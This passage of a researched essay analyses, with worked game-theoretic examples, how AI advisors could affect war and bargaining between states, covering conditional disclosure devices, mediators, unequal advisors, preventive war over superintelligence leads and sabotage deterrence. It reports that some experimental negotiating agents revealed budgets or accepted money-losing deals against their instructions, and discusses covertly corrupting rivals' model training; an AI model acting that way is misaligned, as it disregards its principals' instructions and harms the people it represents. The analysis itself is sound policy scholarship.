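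Inspectors who confirm the rival's strength will also find its weak point, so a strong rival may refuse inspection. If the first country thinks the rival is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes a harsh offer, and a strong rival fights even though it could have proved its strength. Clifton notes that unravelling would work again if the rival could reveal its strength without revealing the weak point, but that such a limited disclosure may be difficult.

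### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that the rivals exchange secrets only under binding conditions. Each side hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device before acting. The device reveals its owner's secrets and carries out an agreed settlement if the other device will do the same. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and takes whatever action would punish the other side most. In the example, the strong country would reveal its strength and its weak point together, but only to a rival whose device had already ruled out attacking the weak point.

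With such devices, rivals can provably reach any feasible settlement that gives each side at least what it could expect while the other was punishing it. These include every settlement that wastes nothing, so war is no longer inevitable. Neither side gains by switching to a different device, because switching would trigger the punishment. The proof does not assume a mediator or an enforcer.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each side must be able to prove its secrets but not fake them. Each side's device must control what that side does, and the other side must be able to confirm this. The rivals must start from the same beliefs about what secrets each might have, and if the settlement involves a lottery, they need a source of randomness that both trust. The theorem also shows only that a peaceful outcome is stable once both sides have chosen matching devices. It doesn't show how they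 would agree on which settlement to write into them.

The simplest version of the device cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so two equally peaceful programs with different code would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that responds to what the other program would do rather than to its code. Two such programs could go on checking each other forever, so theirs occasionally cooperates without checking. This ends the loop but gives a cheat a small chance to exploit the unchecked cooperation.

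A more basic problem for real systems is that a rival that reads a program's code may find the secrets in it before agreeing to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the secrets in a separate part of the program, or placing copies of both AIs in a sealed computer. The copies could examine each other completely, but the computer would release only what both sides' rules allowed and would erase everything if a copy tried to send more. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different developers may build incompatible devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton themselves say that current institutions and AI systems lack the necessary transparency and ability to commit.

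An AI that only advises could not meet the conditions anyway. If A's leader learns where B's weak point is, the leader can order an attack whatever A's advisor has promised. The sealed computer is more likely to work, since it might report to A's leader that B is strong without revealing the weak point. But both governments would have to trust it with their most valuable secrets, and a single flaw could expose those secrets.

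### What a neutral mediator can and cannot do

Rivals might instead confide in a neutral AI that carries messages between them. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, prove that this achieves nothing that direct talks could not if the secrets concern the costs of war and the mediator knows only what the two sides tell it. In the example, if the mediator would pass the truth to A, a high-cost B has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to A. B can safely be honest with a mediator that keeps quiet, but then A's demand does not change. The theorem holds whatever the mediator wants and however many rounds of private talks it conducts, and intelligence alone would not help an AI mediator escape it.

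The theorem does not apply to a mediator that can check claims or has information of its own. In 1990 the American official Robert Gates visited India and Pakistan with intelligence and war-game results suggesting that neither would benefit from a war. An AI that could estimate a leader's resolve from years of their past decisions might have a similar advantage. Historical evidence fits the theorem. When Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states, they found that mediators who only passed on information, without an outside source, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

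Rivals would still have to believe the mediator. Kydd (2002) points out in *Which Side Are You On?* that the mediator's credibility matters most when it urges one side to demand less because the other will fight. A mediator that cares only about peace has reason to say this whether or not it is true. An AI built to report accurately, with no preference between war and peace, would avoid the problem if both sides could confirm it was built that way.

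A mediator can do more when the secret is military strength. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) study two sides, each either strong or weak, that privately report their strength to a mediator. When one is strong and the other weak, the mediator sometimes proposes terms that favour the strong side and sometimes an even split. A strong side offered an even split therefore can't tell whether its rival is weak, and accepts. A weak side has less to fear from admitting it is weak, because the mediator may never reveal it.

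The mediator must sometimes walk away when both sides report strength, and let them fight, because otherwise weak sides would claim to be strong. A mediator that follows this rule prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions. But a mediator who wants peace will be tempted to keep trying, and if the rivals expect that, they will exaggerate their strength. Software might follow the rule more reliably than a diplomat would, although its makers would have to accept that it would sometimes let a war happen that it could have tried to stop.

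In some disputes, no procedure that relies on unproven claims and lets both sides walk away can rule out war. Suppose A and B are fighting over a prize worth 100, and war would cost each side 5. A is equally likely to have a 70% or a 40% chance of winning, and only A knows which. A strong A needs at least 65 to accept peace. If the procedure never leads to war, a weak A can always pretend to be strong, so it must get at least 65 as well. That leaves B with at most 35 in every case. But B's average chance of winning is 45%, so war is worth 40 to it and it refuses. This example follows the general result in Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, which holds for any sequence of offers, talks or mediation.

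More destructive wars are easier to prevent. If war would cost each side 10, a strong A would accept 60 and B would give up to 65, so any fixed division between those figures would always keep the peace. In the less destructive war, an outsider could also close the gap by adding 5 to the prize. When the costs of war are the only secret, a fixed division that matches the known odds of winning always prevents war. In the first example, A would get 60 and B would get 40, and both would prefer this to war. But if A thinks B is equally likely to have high or low costs, its gamble is worth 75, so A has no reason to accept 60 if it can make demands instead.

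### Advisors that refuse to deceive anyone

Developers might train an advisor never to deceive anyone, including its principal's rivals. This could hurt the principal, who could no longer bluff through the advisor. It could also help, because a rival would have reason to believe what the advisor says. Which effect is larger depends on what the rival would have done without that information.

Suppose B adopts such an advisor, A knows that the advisor never lies, and the advisor tells A what war would cost B. A then demands 70 from B if that cost is low and 100 if it is high.

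| A's estimate that B's cost is high | B's advisor | A's average | B's average | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | may bluff | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 30% | tells the truth | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| 50% | may bluff | 75 | 15 | 50% |
| 50% | tells the truth | 85 | 15 | 0 |

At 30%, A would have made the safe demand anyway, so the honest advisor prevents no war and B loses an average of 9. At 50%, honesty prevents a war half the time, but A receives the whole benefit. B can do better by having its advisor disclose B's cost only if A first agrees to lower both demands by 5. A would then average 80 and B 20, so both would gain. This simple form of conditional disclosure would require A to keep the agreement after learning B's cost.

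An advisor that never lies can still decline to answer, but A may learn something from the refusal. If B's advisor answers whenever B's cost is low, its silence reveals that the cost is high. To protect the secret, it would have to refuse in every case, and then its honesty would give A no information. B's choice of advisor can also reveal its position if B makes it during a crisis, since a government with nothing to hide would be more willing to choose an honest one. To avoid this, B would have to adopt the advisor before it knew whether honesty would help.

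A must also be able to confirm that B's advisor is honest, since any advisor can claim to be. Even an honest advisor can only report what it believes. B's leader could give it false figures, keep it away from the relevant records, or send a human diplomat to bluff instead. A would have reason to trust the advisor only if B had also given up these workarounds, and a government that expected to need a bluff later might not agree to that.

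## What happens when one side has the better advisor?

In most of the examples so far, the rival advisors have been equally capable. In practice, one side will probably have a better model or more computers to run it on. Whether this inequality makes war more likely depends on how much the other side knows about it and how it affects the losses from fighting.

### A known advantage

Suppose again that A and B dispute a prize worth 100 and that war would cost each of them 10. A better advisor improves A's war plans and raises its chance of winning from 60% to 80%. If both sides know this, A needs at least 70 to settle instead of 50, but B has no more reason to fight than before. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, reaches the same conclusion about military AI in general. A state that faces a stronger, AI-equipped army should be more willing to make concessions, which makes war less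 likely and successful coercion more likely.

A's advisor might instead be better only at bargaining. At the original odds, splitting the savings from peace evenly would give A 60 and B 40. A skilled negotiator could raise A's share to at most 70, because B can get 30 by fighting. The cost of war therefore limits how much B can lose in bargaining, as long as B knows what it would get from a war. If A's advisor could convince B that B's army had no chance of winning, A could get more than 70.

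Nuclear weapons reduce the value of better war plans. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. The attacker could never test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its behaviour or disconnect key systems from networks. If war would do each side more harm than the whole prize is worth, both prefer any division to fighting, whether A's chance of winning is 60% or 80%. But then the option of fighting no longer limits how much of the prize a skilled negotiator can win.

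### An advantage of unknown size

B can photograph A's data centres from space and estimate how much electricity they use, but B can't tell from this how good A's best model is. Kreps points out that AI has no visible indicators comparable to missile counts, because progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. She expects uncertainty about AI, more than AI's power, to lead states to miscalculate.

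Suppose B makes A a single offer without knowing whether A's advisor has raised A's chance of winning to 80% or left it at 60%. If B offers 70, A will accept in either case and B will keep 30. If B offers 50, A will accept only if its advisor has made no difference, and B will keep 50. Otherwise A will fight, and B will get 10 on average. The low offer is better for B whenever it thinks a strong advisor is less than 50% likely. At 40%, the low offer is worth an average of 34 to B and carries a 40% risk of war. If B knew how much the advisor had helped, it would offer 70 or 50 accordingly, and A would accept instead of fighting.

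A's rival would have little reason to believe A's description of its advisor, since A could exaggerate. Demonstrating the advisor could reveal military secrets, because, as Lindsay notes, many military uses of AI depend on stealth and surprise. He concludes that if AI makes a state more powerful without reducing uncertainty, deterrence is more likely to fail.

Kreps hopes that published evaluations and estimates of computing power would let rivals follow each other's progress, although she accepts that a state betting on a temporary lead might prefer secrecy. Even if rivals disclosed all their test scores, some uncertainty would remain, because a model's score on a public test doesn't show how much it would improve a particular army's plans.

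### AI that makes war cheaper

An advisor can somewhat reduce the lives and money its principal loses in a war through better planning and logistics. Autonomous weapons could reduce these losses more because they replace soldiers. If the losses fell from 10 to 2 for each side in a dispute over a prize worth 100, and A had a 60% chance of winning, both sides would prefer a deal to war only if it gave A between 58 and 62. Even a small disagreement about A's chances could then rule out a deal.

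RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, studies this problem with a model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic costs of fighting or increasing its political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. It also finds that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention, which is some evidence against a political effect, at least in Russia.

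AI can also raise the other side's cost of war. If A's cost fell to 2 but B's rose to 30, A's share in a deal could be from 58 to 90, a wider range than before. Lindsay mentions both possibilities and doubts that the cost of war will become low in practice, since both sides in Ukraine have used drones in a long war of attrition.

Lindsay also describes a problem with threats that require little sacrifice to carry out. A state that sends robots may be doing so because they work best or because it can't tolerate casualties, and its enemy can't tell which. An enemy that suspects low resolve may test it by killing civilians. In line with this, he cites evidence that militants subjected to drone attacks tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians.

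### When the rival adapts to good advice

In the earlier game with a strong or weak defender, the defender lost out because its AI could prove things publicly. Mattsson and colleagues show that private advice can also hurt the side that receives it. In their example, two situations are equally likely, and only the defender's AI knows which is real. The defender can guess or decline to guess. At the same time, an attacker chooses between two moves, L and R.

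| Defender's choice | If the attacker chooses L | If the attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 4, attacker 0 |
| Declines to guess | defender 1, attacker 0 | defender 3, attacker 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | defender −10, attacker 0 | defender −10, attacker 0 |

Without the AI, the defender declines, because a guess would be wrong half the time and leave the defender worse off on average. The attacker expects this and chooses R, and the defender gets 3. With the AI, the defender can always guess correctly, and does so because a correct guess is better than declining no matter what the attacker does. An attacker that knows about the AI therefore switches to L, and the defender gets 2. The attacker gets 1 in both cases.

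The same payoffs also show what happens when the attacker is mistaken about whether the defender has an AI.

| Defender's payoff | Attacker thinks there is no AI | Attacker thinks there is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defender has no AI | 3 | 1 |
| Defender has an AI | 4 | 2 |

The AI's advice raises the defender's payoff by 1 whatever the attacker believes, but the attacker's belief that the defender has an AI lowers the defender's payoff by 2. The defender would therefore do best with a secret advisor, and would deny having one. A defender without an AI would also deny having one, but if the attacker didn't believe the denial, its payoff would be only 1. A state with a good advisor may have reason to hide it, which adds to its rival's uncertainty.

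As in the earlier game, the AI could restore the original outcome by committing to give no useful advice, but an ordinary promise wouldn't be enough. If the attacker believed the promise and chose R, the defender could secretly consult the AI and get 4. The attacker would need a way to confirm that the AI could not help, for example because it had no access to the relevant intelligence.

Private advice can backfire if it leads a rival to switch to a move that works well against a well-informed opponent. For instance, an army that expects its enemy to predict every raid might use bombardment instead.

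### Offers that the weaker side cannot check

Suppose A's advisor drafts a long treaty on borders, trade and weapons. The treaty is worth 40 to B if it works as A claims, but only 20 if it contains a loophole that B's advisor can't find. War is worth 30 to B, so B should sign only if it thinks a loophole is less than 50% likely. B knows that A could have hidden one and would profit from it. B may therefore refuse an honest treaty that would have left both sides better off.

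A could respond with a simpler offer, such as a fixed border and a single payment, that B can evaluate without help. This might prevent a war, but the rivals would lose any extra gains from the more complicated treaty.

People also reject good proposals from AI systems on their own side. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI that was better at the game than humans. When the AI only gave advice, players often changed, overrode or ignored its proposals, and their groups did not earn significantly more. Groups earned significantly more when players could let the AI trade for them, but only 19% of participants preferred this, while 44% preferred the advisor. B's leader would have much more reason to distrust a proposal from A's advisor.

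### Experiments with unequal agents

Recent experiments have measured what people or firms might lose when a weaker AI bargains for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company set up in December 2025, in which AI agents traded real possessions on behalf of 69 of its employees. Each employee told an AI what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then bargained for them without asking for approval.

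Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

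The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants gave deals by the two models almost identical fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint between unfair to one party and unfair to the other. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

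*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property between nine AI models. When a weak model sold to a strong one, it received about 9.5% less on average than a strong seller would have, and 14% less in the worst case. Weak buyers overpaid by about 2%. The simulation had no human principals who could have noticed these losses. Many buyer agents also revealed their budgets, despite instructions to do so only when necessary, and some then paid more than the list price. A state's advisor that made a similar mistake could reveal to a rival how much the state would concede.

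*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between AI models, including some that paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The buyer got 52% of the gains when GPT-5.2 was buying, but only 35% when GPT-5.2 was selling. These unequal pairs always reached a deal, and their total gains were about as large as those of equal pairs. The inequality therefore changed how the gains were split without preventing agreement, much as a known advantage in power does in the bargaining model.

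The more capable model did not always win more. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' flagship models. The division depended more on how patient the researchers told each agent to be than on which model was used. In 19.2% of negotiations between models in the least capable tier, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money, even though its instructions forbade this. The most capable models never did so. A poorly advised state might therefore accept a deal worse than war, as well as refuse a good one.

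These experiments are only a rough guide to relations between states. Lindsay notes that commerce relies on currencies, contracts and courts, which rivals under anarchy lack. A shopper who dislikes an offer can usually walk away, but a state that walks away may face war. Governments also have diplomats and analysts who can question an AI's advice, while Anthropic's employees had no chance to intervene. But Anthropic could see who had lost only because it ran the same market several times. A government would see a single negotiation and might never learn what a better advisor would have won.

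### Sharing the better advisor

Giving the weaker side better advice is one way to reduce the inequality. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two proposals for consumers: a basic AI service for everyone, and a system that matches agents with others of similar ability. States can't choose rivals of equal ability, but A could give B access to A's advisor. B could then use the advisor to check A's treaty for loopholes, and could test it to learn how good it is.

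A might lose a lot by sharing its advisor with B. If the advisor had raised A's chance of winning to 80% and B's access to it lowered that chance back to 60%, the least that B would have to offer A would fall from 70 to 50. A would lose much less by sharing an advisor that only checked treaties. In the treaty example, A would gain 10 by helping B check the text, because it would get 60 if B signed the honest treaty and 50 from a war. However, a general-purpose model that is good at finding loopholes may also be good at finding weaknesses in A's defences.

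B would also have to believe that A had not tampered with the shared model or kept a better one for itself, which raises the problem of inspection. Ronald Reagan offered to share the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned defence against nuclear missiles, with the Soviet Union, but according to the Nuclear Museum, Mikhail Gorbachev did not find the offer credible.

A could let B use the model on A's computers, or it could give B the weights. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) compare these two kinds of access, mainly for people and companies, though they expect similar dynamics between states. A user of a hosted model avoids the cost of running it but depends on the provider for access and updates. If B relied on a model hosted by A, A could cut off B's advisor during a crisis and might be able to read the questions B's leaders ask it.

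If B had the weights, it would control its own copy, but it would still need computers and engineers to run it. A might be able to run many more copies, so the two sides' advice could remain unequal even with identical models. A also couldn't take the weights back, and B might leak them or pass them on. Fearon considers war between great powers a lesser danger from advanced AI than the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups. If the model could help people build such weapons, sharing it might make war between the two states less likely but increase the danger to both from others.

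## Would a rival attack before the other side's AI pulls ahead?

A state may tolerate its rival's present lead in AI but fear how large that lead will become. If it expects to lose any later war, it may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war and treat it as a commitment problem. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and its rival would like to accept. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The rivals could therefore fight even if their AI advisors agreed on every fact.

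### When today's concessions are not enough

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains how such a war can start between rivals with no secrets from each other. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide today and another 100 tomorrow. If they fight, each side loses 10 and the winner keeps everything from then on. B has a 0.7 chance of winning a war today, so over both days war is worth 130 to B (140 minus 10) and 50 to A (60 minus 10). Peace would save the 20 they would lose by fighting. If B got 70 and A got 30 each day, both would be better off than if they fought.

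But A is building a much better AI, and by tomorrow B's chance of winning will be only 0.1. A could then expect 90 minus 10, or 80, from a war, so it will accept no less than 80 in a deal, which leaves B at most 20. Today A can offer B at most the whole 100. B can therefore get at most 120 from peace, less than the 130 it expects from attacking today, so it attacks.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails if the amount one side can secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than peace would save. In this example, the amount A can secure by fighting grows by 30, from 50 to 80, and peace saves only 20. A smaller or slower shift can make a deal possible.

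| B's chance of winning | A can get from a war at the next step | Most B can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 70% to 10% | 80 | 120 | B attacks |
| Falls from 70% to 20% | 70 | 130 | B is indifferent |
| Falls from 70% to 30% | 60 | 140 | A deal is possible |
| Falls from 70% to 10% in three equal steps | 65 | 135 | A deal is possible |

The last row splits the two days into four half-days, with 50 to divide in each, and B's chance drops by 20 percentage points after each of the first three. After the first half-day, A could get 65 by fighting over the remaining 150, which leaves up to 85 for B. If B also gets the first 50, its total can reach 135, so it has no need to attack. The same is true at each later step.

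The table shows the most B could get, and B may expect less. If A will be the better negotiator tomorrow and keep everything saved by avoiding war, B will get only what a war tomorrow would be worth to it. In that case, B would attack today unless its chance of winning tomorrow were at least 40%. An AI that makes A better at bargaining can therefore give B another reason to attack early.

Powell also analyses rivals who share a prize indefinitely, where a war destroys a fraction d of the prize from then on. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, B attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys 20%, the fall must be larger than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no fall is large enough, because A would lose so much in a later war that A would still leave B a large share to avoid one.

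That protection disappears if A's AI will eventually let A win a war while losing almost nothing. B could then expect to keep nothing, and might prefer even a very destructive war today to peace. So whether superintelligence could reduce A's losses this far matters more than whether it would make A stronger.

### A lead with no end

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), Delaney argues that superintelligence creates an especially severe commitment problem. The first country to develop it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to impose its preferred outcomes and keep doing so. It might gain that advantage by outgrowing the rest of the world economically, inventing new weapons or undermining its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain such an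 advantage.

States have some reason to keep their agreements today because others can retaliate or refuse to deal with them later. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer have to worry about either. Delaney points out that other countries would find accepting a rival's superintelligence far more attractive than risking a nuclear war if its owner could guarantee that it would share the resulting wealth and not overpower anyone.

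The country that is ahead may also have a reason to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one.

Powell's model may explain this. In the example, B attacks because it is strong today and expects to be weak tomorrow. A state with the only advanced AI could be in the same position if it expected others to catch up. A state that is already behind may have a much lower chance of winning, and so less to gain from fighting now. If B's chance of winning today were only 30%, war would be worth 50 to it, so it would do better to take most of today's 100 and accept its decline.

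The suddenness of a power shift also matters when rivals bargain over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967 (one of Powell's examples) or perhaps advanced computer chips today. A side that gives some of these up makes its rival stronger, and the rival can then demand more. Fearon found that a series of such concessions need not lead to war if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. War becomes possible if one concession causes a jump in power. Powell shows that this jump has to be fairly large when war destroys a lasting share of the prize.

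### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state, which is also a reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, he argues, because a state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. If it feared losing its deterrent, it could smuggle small devices into its rival's territory or release underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defences.

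A nuclear state needs little conventional power to deter invasion. North Korea's economy, for example, is tiny compared with South Korea's, China's or America's, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure. Fearon concludes that fear of another state getting advanced AI first does not justify preventive attacks.

Others also doubt that a decisive advantage is likely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a side with such an advantage would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. One reader who had investigated the question replied to Delaney that the chance was below 10%, partly because there might be effective defences against drone swarms and other proposed weapons.

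Fearon admits he has no answer to some hypothetical AI abilities, such as brainwashing a country's leaders. He also accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against a nuclear force that did not adapt. But a state whose deterrent is weakening can add submarines, decoys and hidden launchers instead of attacking, which in the model keeps a later war damaging for the rival. The sceptics' case therefore seems strong for countries with well-protected arsenals and enough time to adapt them. It seems weaker for a state without nuclear weapons, or for one that expects its rival to advance faster than it can rebuild its forces.

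A state may also attack because of a danger that does not exist. In another chapter, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than how close AI really is or what it can do. If leaders believe that a rival will soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces, they may act on that belief even if the technology could never work.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state could try to stop a rival's AI project without starting a full war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would do this, and called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". In their view, a state with a monopoly on superintelligence would endanger every other great power, whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it. Great powers would therefore disable a rival's project before it gained a monopoly, by covertly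 corrupting a model's training or, if necessary, physically attacking data centres. If every state expected this response, none would try for a monopoly.

Sabotage deterrence resembles nuclear deterrence, but Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it reverses the logic. During the Cold War, each side felt fairly safe because a first strike could not stop the other from retaliating. Sabotage deterrence instead depends on a constant threat to strike first.

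Mazarr, a researcher at the think tank RAND, also doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other and might strike because of a misunderstanding.

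Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises his research with Alexandre Debs, which helps explain when a threat like this could work. They argue that large, rapid shifts in power usually come from a state's decision to invest in military strength, not from economic growth that nobody chose. If a rival could see the investment perfectly, it would respond with preventive war. The state expects this and does not invest, so peace always prevails. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about whether the state is investing.

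In the worked example, A would get 50 if its AI project provoked a war. Without the project, it could get between 50 and 70 from a peaceful deal. So A would gain nothing from a project that B was certain to notice and attack before it was finished. But if A could hide the project until then, it would get at least 80 tomorrow.

This supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's idea in principle, but makes Mazarr's objections more serious. The deterrent works only if both sides can tell which projects would trigger an attack. A government may also be unwilling to give up data centres that its hospitals and factories use, and its rival may be unable to tell this ordinary growth from a bid for dominance. The shift in power would then be closer to the one in Powell's model, which happens whether or not anyone chooses it.

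Some methods of attack create a different danger because they demand little of the attacker. Mueller's list includes cyberattacks, assassinations and sabotage that the victim may be unable to trace. He notes that if a state loses almost nothing by trying, it has little reason to hold back, even when the chance of success is tiny. Sabotage might therefore be common and still fail to stop a large AI programme. It could also lead to the wider war it was supposed to replace if the victim retaliated.

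RAND researchers have proposed ways to make such attacks less useful. Mazarr suggests dispersing, hiding and defending AI infrastructure, building spare capacity and keeping up in AI development, alongside mutual promises of restraint. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends resilience and defences against AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. By protecting a project from sabotage, these measures could also worry a rival that saw sabotage as its last chance to avoid domination.

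### How likely did preventive action seem in 2026?

Analysts still disagree widely about the risk of preventive conflict. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme and Burdette and his colleagues at the low one. They disagree partly about how quickly power would shift. Mazarr, writing in February 2026, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. New discoveries would also take time to test and manufacture. In the worked example, a gradual shift like this makes a deal possible.

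Mazarr reports that American officials and AI leaders assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. According to most reports he had seen, Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model, not a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might even prefer to let the United States develop advanced AI first, then copy it and try to use it better. In that case, attacking American laboratories would destroy work that China hoped to copy.

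Official statements point in the same direction. In January 2026, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. The stated aim was to stay ahead, not to attack a rival's project. But a rival that feared American dominance could take the announcement as evidence that its fear was justified.

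All this is limited evidence about what governments would do in a crisis, since a government planning sabotage would have good reason to hide it. Mazarr himself says attitudes could change if a single, profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence.

Foreign leaders might also fail to notice the danger. Another reader of Delaney's essay expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and its military uses to spread slowly. Patell and Guest give some evidence against this. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers connected the achievement with American state power, even though a private company had built it.

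### A false fear or a true one

Aligned advisors could prevent a war that a mistaken forecast would otherwise cause. Suppose B is unsure whether A's AI will lower B's chance of winning from 70% to 10% or leave it unchanged. A offers B the whole 100 today, and B expects the two sides to evenly split what they save by not fighting tomorrow. B would then get 10 tomorrow if the odds shift and 70 if they don't. War today is worth 130 to B, so B attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than about 67% likely.

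| B's estimate that the odds will shift | B's average from peace | War today is worth to B | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 158 | 130 | Peace |
| 50% | 140 | 130 | Peace |
| 80% | 122 | 130 | War |

If B's leaders think the shift is 80% likely, an advisor that correctly lowers their estimate to 50% prevents a war. The advisor might show them that their submarines would survive an attack, or that A's new model is far from giving A a usable weapon. Patell and Guest note that a rival could doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. Good advice could correct exaggerated fears on any of these points.

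But an equally honest advisor could raise the estimate from 50% to 80%, and B would attack because it was better informed. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) describes a similar dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They can explain to leaders how much powerful AI could change the world, or say little and hope that AI brings stability when it arrives. Clark thinks the RAND research on preventive attack makes the case against saying little less obvious, because leaders who don't believe in powerful AI have less reason to attack over it.

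In Powell's account of the 1930s, British leaders became more willing to fight as they learned more about Hitler's aims. They were uncertain at first and made concessions that might have satisfied an adversary with more limited aims. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that they could not satisfy Hitler with any concessions they were willing to make. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. An excellent advisor might have told Britain this sooner, and Britain might then have fought sooner.

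A's advisor could also help, because A loses from a preventive war too. In the original example, A gets 50 if B attacks. If A developed its AI more slowly, so that B's chance of winning fell only to 30%, B would have a reason to accept a deal and A would get at least 60. An advisor that cared only about A's interests could therefore recommend giving up some of A's future power. B would still need a reason to believe that A would keep holding back, and A would need to be sure that B wasn't using the delay to catch up.

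## Can AI make promises between rivals binding?

A believable promise could prevent the war in the last example. If A gave B the whole 100 today and promised B another 35 tomorrow, B would get 135 in total, more than the 130 it expects from attacking now. A would get 65 instead of 50. But B attacks today because it knows that by tomorrow a war would be worth nothing to it, and A could then break the promise and demand all 100.

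A would therefore gain from being able to bind itself. The promise would hold if A would lose more than 35 by breaking it, or if A had no way to break it. Several proposed devices would use AI to do this. Some bind a program or an AI system, and others put something the government values beyond its control.

### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide once, at the same time, whether to keep an arms agreement or cheat on it. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

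| | B keeps it | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would rather keep the agreement and get 3 each than cheat and get 1 each. An unconditional promise doesn't help, because if A binds itself to keep the agreement, B can cheat and get 5.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let each player submit a computer program that reads the other's code before choosing a move. Both can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. Each player then gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. He proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by each choosing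 their own move, even at random, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold it to.

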